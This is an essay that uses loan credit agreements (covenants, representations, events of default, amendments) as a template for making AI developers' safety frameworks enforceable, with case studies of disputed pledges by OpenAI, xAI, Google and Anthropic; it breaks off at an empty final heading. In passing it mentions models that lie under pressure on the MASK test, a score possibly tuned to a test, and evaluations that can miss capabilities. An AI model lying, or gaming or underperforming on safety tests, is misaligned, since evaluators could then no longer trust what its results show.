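# Loan covenants, representations and events of default as a template for enforceable AI safety commitments

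## How loan agreements and AI safety pledges are built

A loan covenant is a promise a borrower makes to its lenders about how it will run its business until it has repaid them. Companies that borrow large sums from banks make dozens of these promises in the loan contract, called a credit agreement, which also sets out what the lenders may do if the borrower breaks one. In the past few years, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (developers) have made a different kind of promise by publishing policies on which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Mostly, no second party can enforce these policies, and a developer can rewrite its own. Loan contracts are a sensible place to look for what these policies lack, because bankers and their lawyers have long worked on holding a company to its promises after it has the money.

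### Why a lender wants promises

Suppose a company holds $100 million in cash and must repay a bank $80 million next year. If the company keeps the cash, the bank gets its $80 million and the shareholders keep $20 million. If it instead invests all the cash in a project with an even chance of returning $160 million or $20 million, the average return is $90 million, less than the company invested. But the shareholders now have an even chance of getting $80 million or nothing, which is worth $40 million on average, twice what they would have had. The bank's expected repayment falls from $80 million to $50 million.

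Smith and Warner (1979) argue in *On financial contracting* that when a company might not repay its debt, shareholders who pursue the value of their own shares can lower the value of the debt and of the whole firm. Charging more interest only partly helps, because the parties agree the terms before the temptation arises. Borrowers also have a reason to accept covenants, since a bank that expects them to gamble will charge more or refuse to lend. A believable promise not to gamble therefore makes the loan cheaper.

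Covenants don't fully remove the conflict. Bratton (2006) argued in *Bond Covenants and Creditor Protection* that bondholders accept what remains and rely on monitoring, selling their bonds, diversifying and hedging. In Bratton's view, this approach has worked reasonably well, with the one historical exception of restructurings that load a company with new debt. Bond markets took two decades to reach a stable solution to that problem, which was contractual protection.

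### A credit agreement from front to back

One recent credit agreement belongs to SpaceX, the parent of the AI developer xAI. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and used a $20 billion bridge loan (short-term borrowing that covers a company until longer-term money arrives) to pay off the debts of xAI and the social network X, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*. That June, SpaceX went to the bond market, mostly to refinance the bridge loan, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026). The *Bridge Loan Credit Agreement* (2026) follows the usual order.

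**Conditions** come first and determine whether the banks have to lend on a given day. Before SpaceX could first borrow, it had to provide signed documents, an opinion from its lawyers and an officer's certificate that the company was solvent. The banks also required that nothing had seriously damaged the business since the end of 2024. The LSTA, the trade association of the American loan market, distinguishes conditions that a borrower meets once, at closing, from "ongoing conditions" that it must meet each time it draws money.

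**Representations** are statements of fact that a borrower makes to the banks about itself. SpaceX stated that its accounts fairly presented its finances, and that no written information it had given the banks contained a material misstatement or a misleading omission. For forecasts, it stated only that it had prepared them in good faith, on assumptions it believed were reasonable.

**Affirmative covenants** set out what the borrower must keep doing while it owes the money, and in practice much of this is supplying information. SpaceX had to give its lenders audited accounts within 120 days of the end of each year and quarterly accounts within 60 days of the end of each of the first three quarters. Each set came with a compliance certificate, in which a senior officer certifies that the company is keeping its covenants and shows the calculations. The lenders could also send people to inspect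 the company's properties and books.

The **negative covenants** list what the borrower may not do unless its lenders agree. SpaceX could not sell Starlink, its satellite internet business, or fundamentally change the character of its business as a whole. It could pledge assets to other lenders only under a long list of exceptions. Its leverage ratio (roughly, debt divided by a year's earnings) could not exceed 3.75 at the end of any quarter. That limit rose to 4.25 for a year after a qualifying acquisition.

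The list of **events of default** sets which failures put the whole loan at risk and how long the borrower has to fix them first. For SpaceX, a missed repayment of principal or a breach of any negative covenant was an event of default immediately. Late interest became one after five business days, late accounts after fifteen, and most other breaches thirty days after written notice. Until that time runs out, the failure is only a "default". The list also includes events that aren't broken promises, such as a change in who controls the company or a default on another large debt.

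The lenders' **remedies** were to cancel any money not yet lent, declare the whole loan due immediately (acceleration), and use any other rights the contract and the law gave them. Acceleration was automatic in bankruptcy. Otherwise, no single bank could act alone. The "Required Lenders", a group that together met a voting threshold, had to decide to act, and they did so through the agent, the bank that administered the loan for the rest.

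The clause on **amendments**, near the back of the agreement, determines who can change these terms. SpaceX and the Required Lenders both had to sign, so SpaceX could not loosen a covenant on its own. To postpone a payment or reduce the debt, SpaceX needed the consent of every lender it owed that money to. A waiver, in which lenders agree not to act on a breach, covered only the specific instance for which they gave it.

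Loan agreements mark conditions with "subject to", statements of fact with "represents and warrants" and promises with "shall", because the three are easy to confuse. SpaceX's contract uses all three to deal with default. The banks' duty to make a later payment was subject to there being no default. SpaceX represented that no default had occurred, and it promised to tell the agent promptly if one did.

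Suppose there had been a default that SpaceX's managers had honestly missed. The banks could have withheld the next payment, although SpaceX would not have broken a promise just by failing to meet the condition for that payment. SpaceX's statement that there was no default would have been false, even if made honestly, and a materially false statement could become an event of default. If the managers had then found the problem and not reported it, SpaceX would also have broken its promise to report, and the contract gave it no time to fix that breach.

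### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Governments also pressed companies for commitments. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models before release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more have joined them since.

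Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger a required safeguard or a halt once a model reaches them. OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It committed not to deploy a model past that point until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. When METR compared the twelve companies' policies, nine had some kind of threshold, nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and all twelve had provisions for updating the policy.

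AI safety pledges rest on what a September 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer called an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, delaying release or further development if necessary until it does. In the primer's example, a model could talk a malicious person through making a weapon of mass destruction well enough to give that person a substantial chance of success. The developer may then release the model only in a form that would reliably prevent a determined user from extracting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

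This form is attractive partly because people who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the commitment. Those who expect it soon think they are getting real safeguards, and the others think they are agreeing to little more than some testing.

The "if" condition is harder to establish than a leverage ratio. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and a laboratory and test whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Developers therefore use easier substitutes, such as exam-style biology questions, and reason that if a model fails these, it would fail the real task. Testers can also miss an ability because they prompted the model badly. For these reasons, the Carnegie Endowment primer suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards are due when a model nears the threshold.

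An if-then commitment looks a lot like a covenant, but a capability threshold works differently from a limit on debt. SpaceX would have been in breach if its leverage ratio went over 3.75. A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold only takes on a duty to have safeguards in place, and is in breach if it then releases the model without them. An outsider therefore has to check both whether the model has crossed the threshold and how the developer responded, and the developer usually knows far more about both.

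The frameworks' wording is also often looser than a lender would accept. xAI said its framework set out thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage safety, while the loan its new parent signed a few months later used "shall" and "shall not" throughout. Developers also revise their frameworks. Anthropic's was at version 2.2 in METR's December 2025 comparison and has since reached version 3.1, according to METR's *Published company policies*. A new version may be better than the old one, but the developer can adopt it without the kind of consent a borrower would need from its lender. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though they still draft it themselves.

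### A hypothetical loan with safety terms

SpaceX's covenants fall under 21 headings, none of which concerns the testing or release of AI models. The closest is a general promise that SpaceX and its subsidiaries will obey the law, with an exception for breaches that could not reasonably be expected to seriously harm the business. Any version with explicit safety terms therefore has to be hypothetical.

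In this hypothetical, a developer borrows $10 billion for five years from a group of banks, one of which acts as agent. It draws half at signing and may draw the rest on request during the first two years. It pays interest and gives the usual financial covenants. It also makes safety promises in the same contract and attaches a dated copy of its safety framework, so that publishing a later version on its website doesn't change what it promised.

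The size is realistic. Anthropic took a $2.5 billion five-year credit line in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Snags $2.5 Billion Credit Line as AI Demand Rises*, and in August 2026 it was in talks about one of roughly $10 billion or more, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic may expand credit facility beyond 10 bn ahead of IPO*. The safety terms are the invented part. In outline:

| Part of the contract | Safety term in the hypothetical loan |
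| --- | --- |
| Conditions | The banks need not pay out more money while a required safety test is overdue. |
| Representations | The developer states that the test results it has given the banks are accurate and that it has left out nothing that would change their meaning. |
| Affirmative covenants | The developer runs the tests in the attached framework on schedule and promptly reports any model that reaches a capability threshold. |
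| Negative covenants | The developer does not release a model past a threshold without the safeguards that the framework attaches to it. |
| Events of default | A release in breach of that promise counts at once. A late test report counts only after a cure period, the time the developer has to put things right. |
| Remedies | The banks may refuse further lending or demand early repayment. |
| Amendments | The developer cannot loosen the attached framework without the banks' written consent. |

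On paper this supplies most of what the published frameworks lack, but the banks may not have enough reason to enforce it. In an ordinary loan, the lender is the promisee, the party who can enforce the borrower's promises, and it also loses money when the borrower takes a risk that fails. If a developer releases a dangerous model, much of the harm may fall on people outside the loan agreement, who can't sell their exposure the way Bratton's bondholders can sell a bond. The banks will care about that harm to the extent that it threatens repayment, which could be a lot or hardly at all, and a very profitable release might even make their loan safer.

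It also isn't clear which parts of the contract depend on a loan. Banks can demand early repayment only if they have lent something. But a developer could sign a statement of fact for someone who had lent it nothing, give that person a right to inspect its test records, or agree not to change its framework without their consent.

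## What AI developers have pledged and where the pledges gave way

The first seven companies made their commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more signed in September, and Apple joined the following summer. The eight commitments covered testing, protecting model weights from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated images, among other things. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the sixteen companies had done.

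Researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, keeping the original wording, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every item, and the whole team settled disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%, although those that make no images or audio passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen got zero. The paper gives the average there as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. With eleven zeros and no score above 66.7%, the average can't be higher than about 21%, so this report uses 17%.

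A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company could score zero even if it guarded its weights well and had good security reasons not to disclose how. A lender doesn't face this uncertainty, because a borrower that fails to deliver its compliance certificate is in breach whatever the state of its finances. The two scorers agreed on only about three-quarters of their initial scores, partly because the commitments were so vague. If two careful readers disagree that often, a company has plenty of room to choose the reading it prefers.

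### Three disputes over what a promise covered

Safety frameworks are more specific than the White House pledges, so the source of a dispute is easier to identify. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has followed several disputes. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the watchdog's case against four developers, along with the developers' defences.

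In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models it rated High for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

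In its defence, OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was clear.

Borrowers and lenders also dispute wording, and a borrower with OpenAI's argument might win. But its lenders could act on their own reading, and a court could decide who was right. Here OpenAI wanted to release the model and also had the final say on what its promise meant. There is also a practical problem with its reading, because if the safeguards depend on an ability that nobody can reliably test for, it's hard to see how anyone would establish that they are required. A lender would want a clause for that case, and the simplest would treat the condition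 as met until the borrower shows otherwise.

**xAI and the models a limit applies to.** In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, xAI published a framework with a limit about as clear as a leverage ratio. The company pledged not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will state things it doesn't believe. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

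xAI's justification was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when the model acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%, just inside the limit. That could reflect a more honest model or one tuned to the test, and the score alone can't tell us which.

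An exemption for coding models might be sensible, but by Gallagher's account, xAI's appeared only when there was a model that needed it. SpaceX and its banks, by contrast, agreed on the long list of exceptions in SpaceX's loan before the banks lent any money.

**Google and the identity of a model.** On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

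When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said that it had also run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that the public used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited its predecessor's evaluation.

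That inference is plausible but unconfirmed, and it matters less than it seems to because Google's promise covered updates as well as new models. The comparison of scores is somewhat unfair, since Deep Think uses more computation on each question, but a jump of more than 50 points still looks material. A bank would have asked for a signed statement of which model was running and which evaluations covered it, whereas The Midas Project could only put questions to a spokesperson.

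### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

OpenAI, xAI and Google left their promises unchanged and argued about what they covered, while Anthropic changed its promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first framework of its kind. In it, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models. As late as May 2025, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

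Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that Anthropic cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that security strong enough to keep state-level attackers from stealing model weights now appears only among the recommendations. They note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

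In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the danger from its models and explaining its reasons for going ahead. It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it would grade itself on and described as "not hard commitments".

Some conditional promises to delay remain, though Anthropic itself decides whether they apply. If it has clear evidence that it leads the field with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

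The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers nine versions in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026.

| Version | Main changes |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic commits to pause if safeguards fall behind. |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It replaces prespecified tests with a broader case that a model is far from a threshold, and doubles the maximum time between full assessments to six months. |
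| 2.1, March 2025 | It adds a weapons threshold, splits the AI research threshold in two, and drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance. |
| 2.2, May 2025 | It no longer requires its current security standard to stop sophisticated insiders. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It drops the pause commitment and adds Risk Reports and the Roadmap. |
| 3.1, April 2026 | It clarifies the AI research threshold and states that it remains free to pause. |
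| 3.2, April 2026 | It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. |
| 3.3, May 2026 | It redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. |
| 3.4, July 2026 | It narrows the AI research threshold, must now disclose redactions, and shows unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. |

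Version 3.2 gave the trust new powers, so not all of these changes loosened the policy, and some of the others are hard to classify. In version 3.0, the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. After the revision, damage comparable to COVID-19 was enough, but the model had to be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. One part of the test became easier to meet and another became harder. Lenders watch definitions closely because a borrower that could redefine "debt" could avoid its leverage limit without changing the limit itself.

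An episode from 2024 shows how a lapse can lead to an amendment. Anthropic (2026) records in its public version history that it reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It judged the risk minimal and extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. A bank would probably have forgiven the delay and might have accepted the argument about rushed testing. But forgiving one delay and doubling the interval are separate decisions, and in a loan the lenders would have had to agree to both.

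Just before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the new law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. In version 3.0, Anthropic explains that it wants to keep the main policy focused on the gravest risks and handle legal requirements, which come with their own definitions, in separate documents. That is a reasonable way to organise compliance, but if Gallagher is right, the law enforces Anthropic's vague promises and leaves its detailed ones voluntary.

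### The case for dropping the pause

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, Karnofsky (2026) argues that it is an improvement in its own right. He says that a voluntary pause was never a main goal, and that the policies were meant to push companies to build safeguards quickly, try out practices that regulators might later require, and build agreement about the risks.

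His main objection to the old commitment is that a company pausing alone may not make anyone safer, because some close competitors would see the pause as an opportunity. Anthropic also argues in the policy that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

A lone pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting. Karnofsky doubts that it would, because a developer may be in a "grey zone" where it can no longer show that a model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous either. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the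 risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that stopped on such evidence would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

The next safeguards also looked out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of crossing further thresholds within two years, and many people took the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers by then. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged its own highest security standard "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to get the required protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the business so severely that the effect would be much the same.

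This gave Anthropic a strong reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold. Such a finding could have greatly damaged the company while, in Karnofsky's view, doing little to benefit the public. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the capability or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he thinks people will assess risks more honestly when an unwelcome answer doesn't force the company to stop.

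Karnofsky still believes in public targets, as long as a company can reach them. He credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help). He argues that reachable targets work better, just as a runner trying for a personal best will finish faster than one trying for a world record. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) offers some early support, reporting that the company completed a goal on automated jailbreak testing nearly three months before its target date, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

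A company near its debt limit faces the same pressure to find that it is under the limit. Lenders require audited accounts, and they can waive a breach, so a bad number needn't ruin the borrower. Waivers would transfer well to AI commitments, since people are more willing to report a breach if the result is a negotiation. Audits would help less, because accountants broadly agree on how to measure debt, whereas Anthropic found its preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected.

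The argument against pausing alone is harder to answer with the lending comparison. A covenant protects a bank even if the borrower's rivals are reckless, but one developer's safety promise may do little for the public if another developer releases an equally dangerous model a month later.

### The replies

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic was right to drop the promise openly if it was never going to keep it, but objects that people had relied on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In one public exchange, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger dismissed a critic who doubted that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger has since said he was only describing what the conditions were, not claiming that they would never change.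 Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that Anthropic and many of its staff had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgement.

Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the policy had an escape clause. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, traced how that clause broadened. In the policy's first version, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Mowshowitz sees version 3.0 as a further step because Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first.

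Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause, but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it had kept the commitment and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't. They still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

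They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. I find this the most useful of the replies for drafting a contract, because the problem of pausing while rivals continue barely affects such promises.

Gallagher argues that the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and that the remedy is rules that companies don't write for themselves. Outside audits wouldn't be enough, since Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its thin California framework. Gallagher also cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that developers would abandon these policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.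 This prediction counts against relying on lenders to enforce safety promises.

### A threshold crossed and a voluntary delay

In November 2026 Anthropic made the kind of finding that Karnofsky had worried about. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended share prospectus in which Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research. The company based this finding on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. It did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold.

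Karnofsky had said that crossing a threshold of roughly this kind would have forced a pause or slowdown under the old policy. Under version 3.4, the firmest new duty is an outside review whenever Anthropic significantly redacts a Risk Report on such models. Anthropic announced the crossing early, which fits his claim that honesty gets easier when less depends on the answer. Companies can also be liable to investors for a misleading prospectus, which may have encouraged the early announcement.

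An outside reviewer might have given a warning sooner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On 30 November, Anthropic slowed down anyway. It delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay "very substantial", and more than 100 staff were moving to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as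 Amodei seeks a speed limit*). In the essay announcing these steps, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejected a full stop to AI development but argued for slowing down and for legislation to govern the pace.

Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This counts against the idea that any slowdown by one company must be commercially devastating, but it's weak evidence about the pause Karnofsky had in mind, which might have lasted years. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself, and a six-week pause during which its shares rose probably doesn't qualify.

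More rules may follow, since Anthropic plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). For now, Anthropic can reverse the delay, which was its own decision.

### The missing clauses

Read as a lender's lawyer would read them, these pledges lack four things:

- **A promisee.** People who supported Anthropic or went to work there partly because of the pause commitment had no contractual right to hold the company to it, or to be asked before it changed.
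- **An outside judge of breach.** At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on what the policy means. A third party checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but that review doesn't cover whether the outcomes were safe.
- **Limits on amendment.** Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This creates some friction, and Karnofsky spent about a year pushing for version 3.0. But no outside party has to consent, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.
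- **A consequence.** Apart from penalties under a few new laws, a developer that breaks a pledge mostly faces criticism. Mowshowitz says that this anger was the enforcement mechanism, and complains that Karnofsky treats it as one more reason to stop making firm commitments.

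## Representations and the consequences of a false one

A representation is a statement of fact by the borrower that gives the lender rights if it is false, even if nobody was at fault. The signed statement that a bank would have wanted from Google about which evaluations covered Deep Think is an example. Mallesons' *What is the difference between a warranty and a representation* (2026), a law firm's guide to technology contracts, describes a representation as a statement that the other party may rely on in deciding whether to sign. According to a legal blog at Pace University, the main difference from a covenant is that representations concern the past and present, while covenants mostly concern the future. "Nobody has stolen our model weights" is a representation, and "we will guard our model weights" is a covenant. If a skilled spy stole the weights even though the developer had guarded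 them as promised, the developer could have kept its covenant and still make a false representation by stating that nobody had stolen them.

A bank can act on a false representation by showing only that the statement was wrong, provided the contract attaches a consequence to it. To prove fraud, the bank would also have to show that the borrower knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which requires evidence of what the borrower's managers believed. A JD Supra guide warns that if a sale contract attaches no consequence to a false statement, the buyer usually has a remedy only for fraud. Remedies for false statements in developers' published safety reports are similarly limited, apart from those under some laws against false safety statements and misleading prospectuses.

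Borrowers usually "represent and warrant" these facts, and lawyers disagree about whether the second verb adds anything. Business Law Today's *The Phrase "Represents and Warrants" Is Pointless and Confusing* argues that it doesn't. The dispute matters less to a lender, because a credit agreement makes a materially false statement an event of default whichever verb introduces it.

Representations settle in advance who bears the risk of a mistake. Suppose a borrower's finance team honestly overlooks a $300 million debt at a foreign subsidiary. The bank set its interest rate on the belief that no such debt existed, and it had little chance of finding out otherwise. Because the borrower could have discovered the debt, the contract puts the cost of the mistake on the borrower, which also gives it a good reason to check before it signs.

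### The working parts in SpaceX's loan

In the *Bridge Loan Credit Agreement*, SpaceX made representations under twenty headings, from its accounts to its labour relations. Each had to be true on a particular date. For example, SpaceX vouched for its solvency on the closing date and for its audited accounts as of their date. A later change in the facts didn't make the original statement false.

Lenders deal with later changes partly by having the borrower repeat its representations. Whenever SpaceX asked for more money, the request counted as a statement that its representations were still materially true "on and as of the date of such Credit Extension". This condition didn't cover the representations about lawsuits, environmental compliance, or whether anything had seriously damaged the business since the last audited accounts. If someone had brought a ruinous lawsuit between two drawings,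 the banks couldn't have refused the second one just because the representation about lawsuits was no longer true. In a loan with safety terms, a similar exemption for a representation about stolen model weights could oblige the banks to lend billions of dollars the week after a theft.

Lenders can also ask a borrower to repeat its representations when it wants a concession. On the day it signed the bridge loan, SpaceX got the lenders under an older credit line to waive three breaches that it had reported to them. In the *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Waiver* (2026), SpaceX stated again that its representations were true, and that no default remained after the waiver. The lenders waived only those three breaches, so if there had been a fourth that SpaceX had not disclosed, it would have remained unwaived and SpaceX's statement would have been false.

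Borrowers try to narrow their representations, and Thomson Reuters lists knowledge and materiality qualifiers among the common ways to do it. SpaceX stated, without a knowledge qualifier, that it faced no pending lawsuit that concerned the loan or could seriously harm the business. It made the same statement about threatened or contemplated lawsuits only "to the knowledge of the Borrower". This distinction is sensible because a company can find out whether it is being sued, but not whether someone is considering a lawsuit.

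The contract also has to define whose knowledge counts as the company's. A May 2026 credit agreement of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, defines a company's knowledge as "the actual knowledge of a Responsible Officer". The agreement is on file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Under that definition, the company doesn't count as knowing about a problem if an engineer knows about it but no Responsible Officer does.

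The word "material" screens out trivial errors. When SpaceX drew money, its representations had to be true "in all material respects". Any that already contained a materiality qualifier had to be true in all respects, because otherwise SpaceX would have benefited from the qualifier twice. A more demanding qualifier, "material adverse effect", covers only serious harm. In guidance on loans during the pandemic, LexisNexis warned that lenders relying on an economic downturn to show such an effect would face a high burden of proof.

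A borrower can also list exceptions to a statement in a disclosure schedule at the back of the contract, and lenders often learn more from these exceptions than from the statement. SpaceX used a schedule for claims against its patents, trademarks and copyrights. Listing a claim keeps the borrower's statement true and tells the lenders about the problem before they commit.

If a statement is false, the usual clause gives the borrower no time to correct it. Law Insider's *Representation or Warranty*, an entry in a database of contracts, has 56 examples of a clause that makes a statement an event of default if it was "incorrect in any material respect" on the date the borrower made or repeated it. SpaceX, by contrast, had thirty days after written notice to fix any error that it could.

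### Four safety representations

Lenders' lawyers have started to suggest representations about AI. In National Law Review's *Lenders Beware* (2026), the law firm Goulston & Storrs proposes that borrowers who depend on AI vouch for their rights to training data and "the absence of known model misuse", among other things. The firm's concern is repayment, and it doesn't expect such terms to become standard soon. The developer in the hypothetical $10 billion loan would say more:

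| Subject | Draft representation |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluations | The results given to the banks identify the model tested, include every test run under the attached framework, and come from a serious effort to bring out each dangerous capability. |
| Model weights | Except as listed in Schedule A, nobody has obtained the weights of a covered model without authorisation. |
| Incidents | Except as listed in Schedule B, no serious safety incident has occurred in the testing, internal use or public use of a covered model. |
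| Public report | The published safety report on each covered model agrees in all material respects with the developer's internal findings, and omits nothing that would make it misleading. |

The developer would make these statements when it draws the first $5 billion and repeat them when it draws the rest.

The words "serious effort" in the statement on evaluations need a definition, because a developer can get a reassuringly low score by prompting its model badly. The contract could attach a protocol that requires testers to use a version of the model without its trained refusals, give it suitable tools, allow many attempts at each task, and spend a minimum time improving their prompts.

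The developer would ask for a knowledge qualifier on a representation that its weights haven't been stolen, limiting it to thefts the developer knows about, because a skilled thief may leave no trace. The banks could reply that the developer runs its own security, the same argument that makes a borrower bear the risk of a debt it overlooked. A compromise modeled on SpaceX's lawsuit clause would cover all actual thefts, known or not, but only those attempts the developer knew about. Covering unknown thefts would matter only if they later came to light, and demanding repayment wouldn't get the weights back.

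Most of the useful information about incidents would be in the schedule. A developer would probably list every near miss it could think of, since leaving one out could put the loan in default. The banks might then need help working out which entries in a very long list matter. They would also need a right to refuse the second $5 billion because of a new entry. Without that right, the developer could keep its representation true after any incident just by adding the incident to the list.

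The statement about the public report would penalize a developer for hiding a bad result, but it wouldn't make the developer behave any better. OpenAI could probably have signed it truthfully for GPT-5.3-Codex, because it had disclosed the doubts about its safeguards, though only on page 29. A covenant would have to address whether OpenAI should have released the model.

"Material" would also need a new definition. A fact is normally material to a bank if it bears on repayment, but an error in a bioweapons evaluation might not affect repayment. For these four statements, a fact should count as material if it could change which safeguards the framework requires.

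### When an honest evaluation misses a capability

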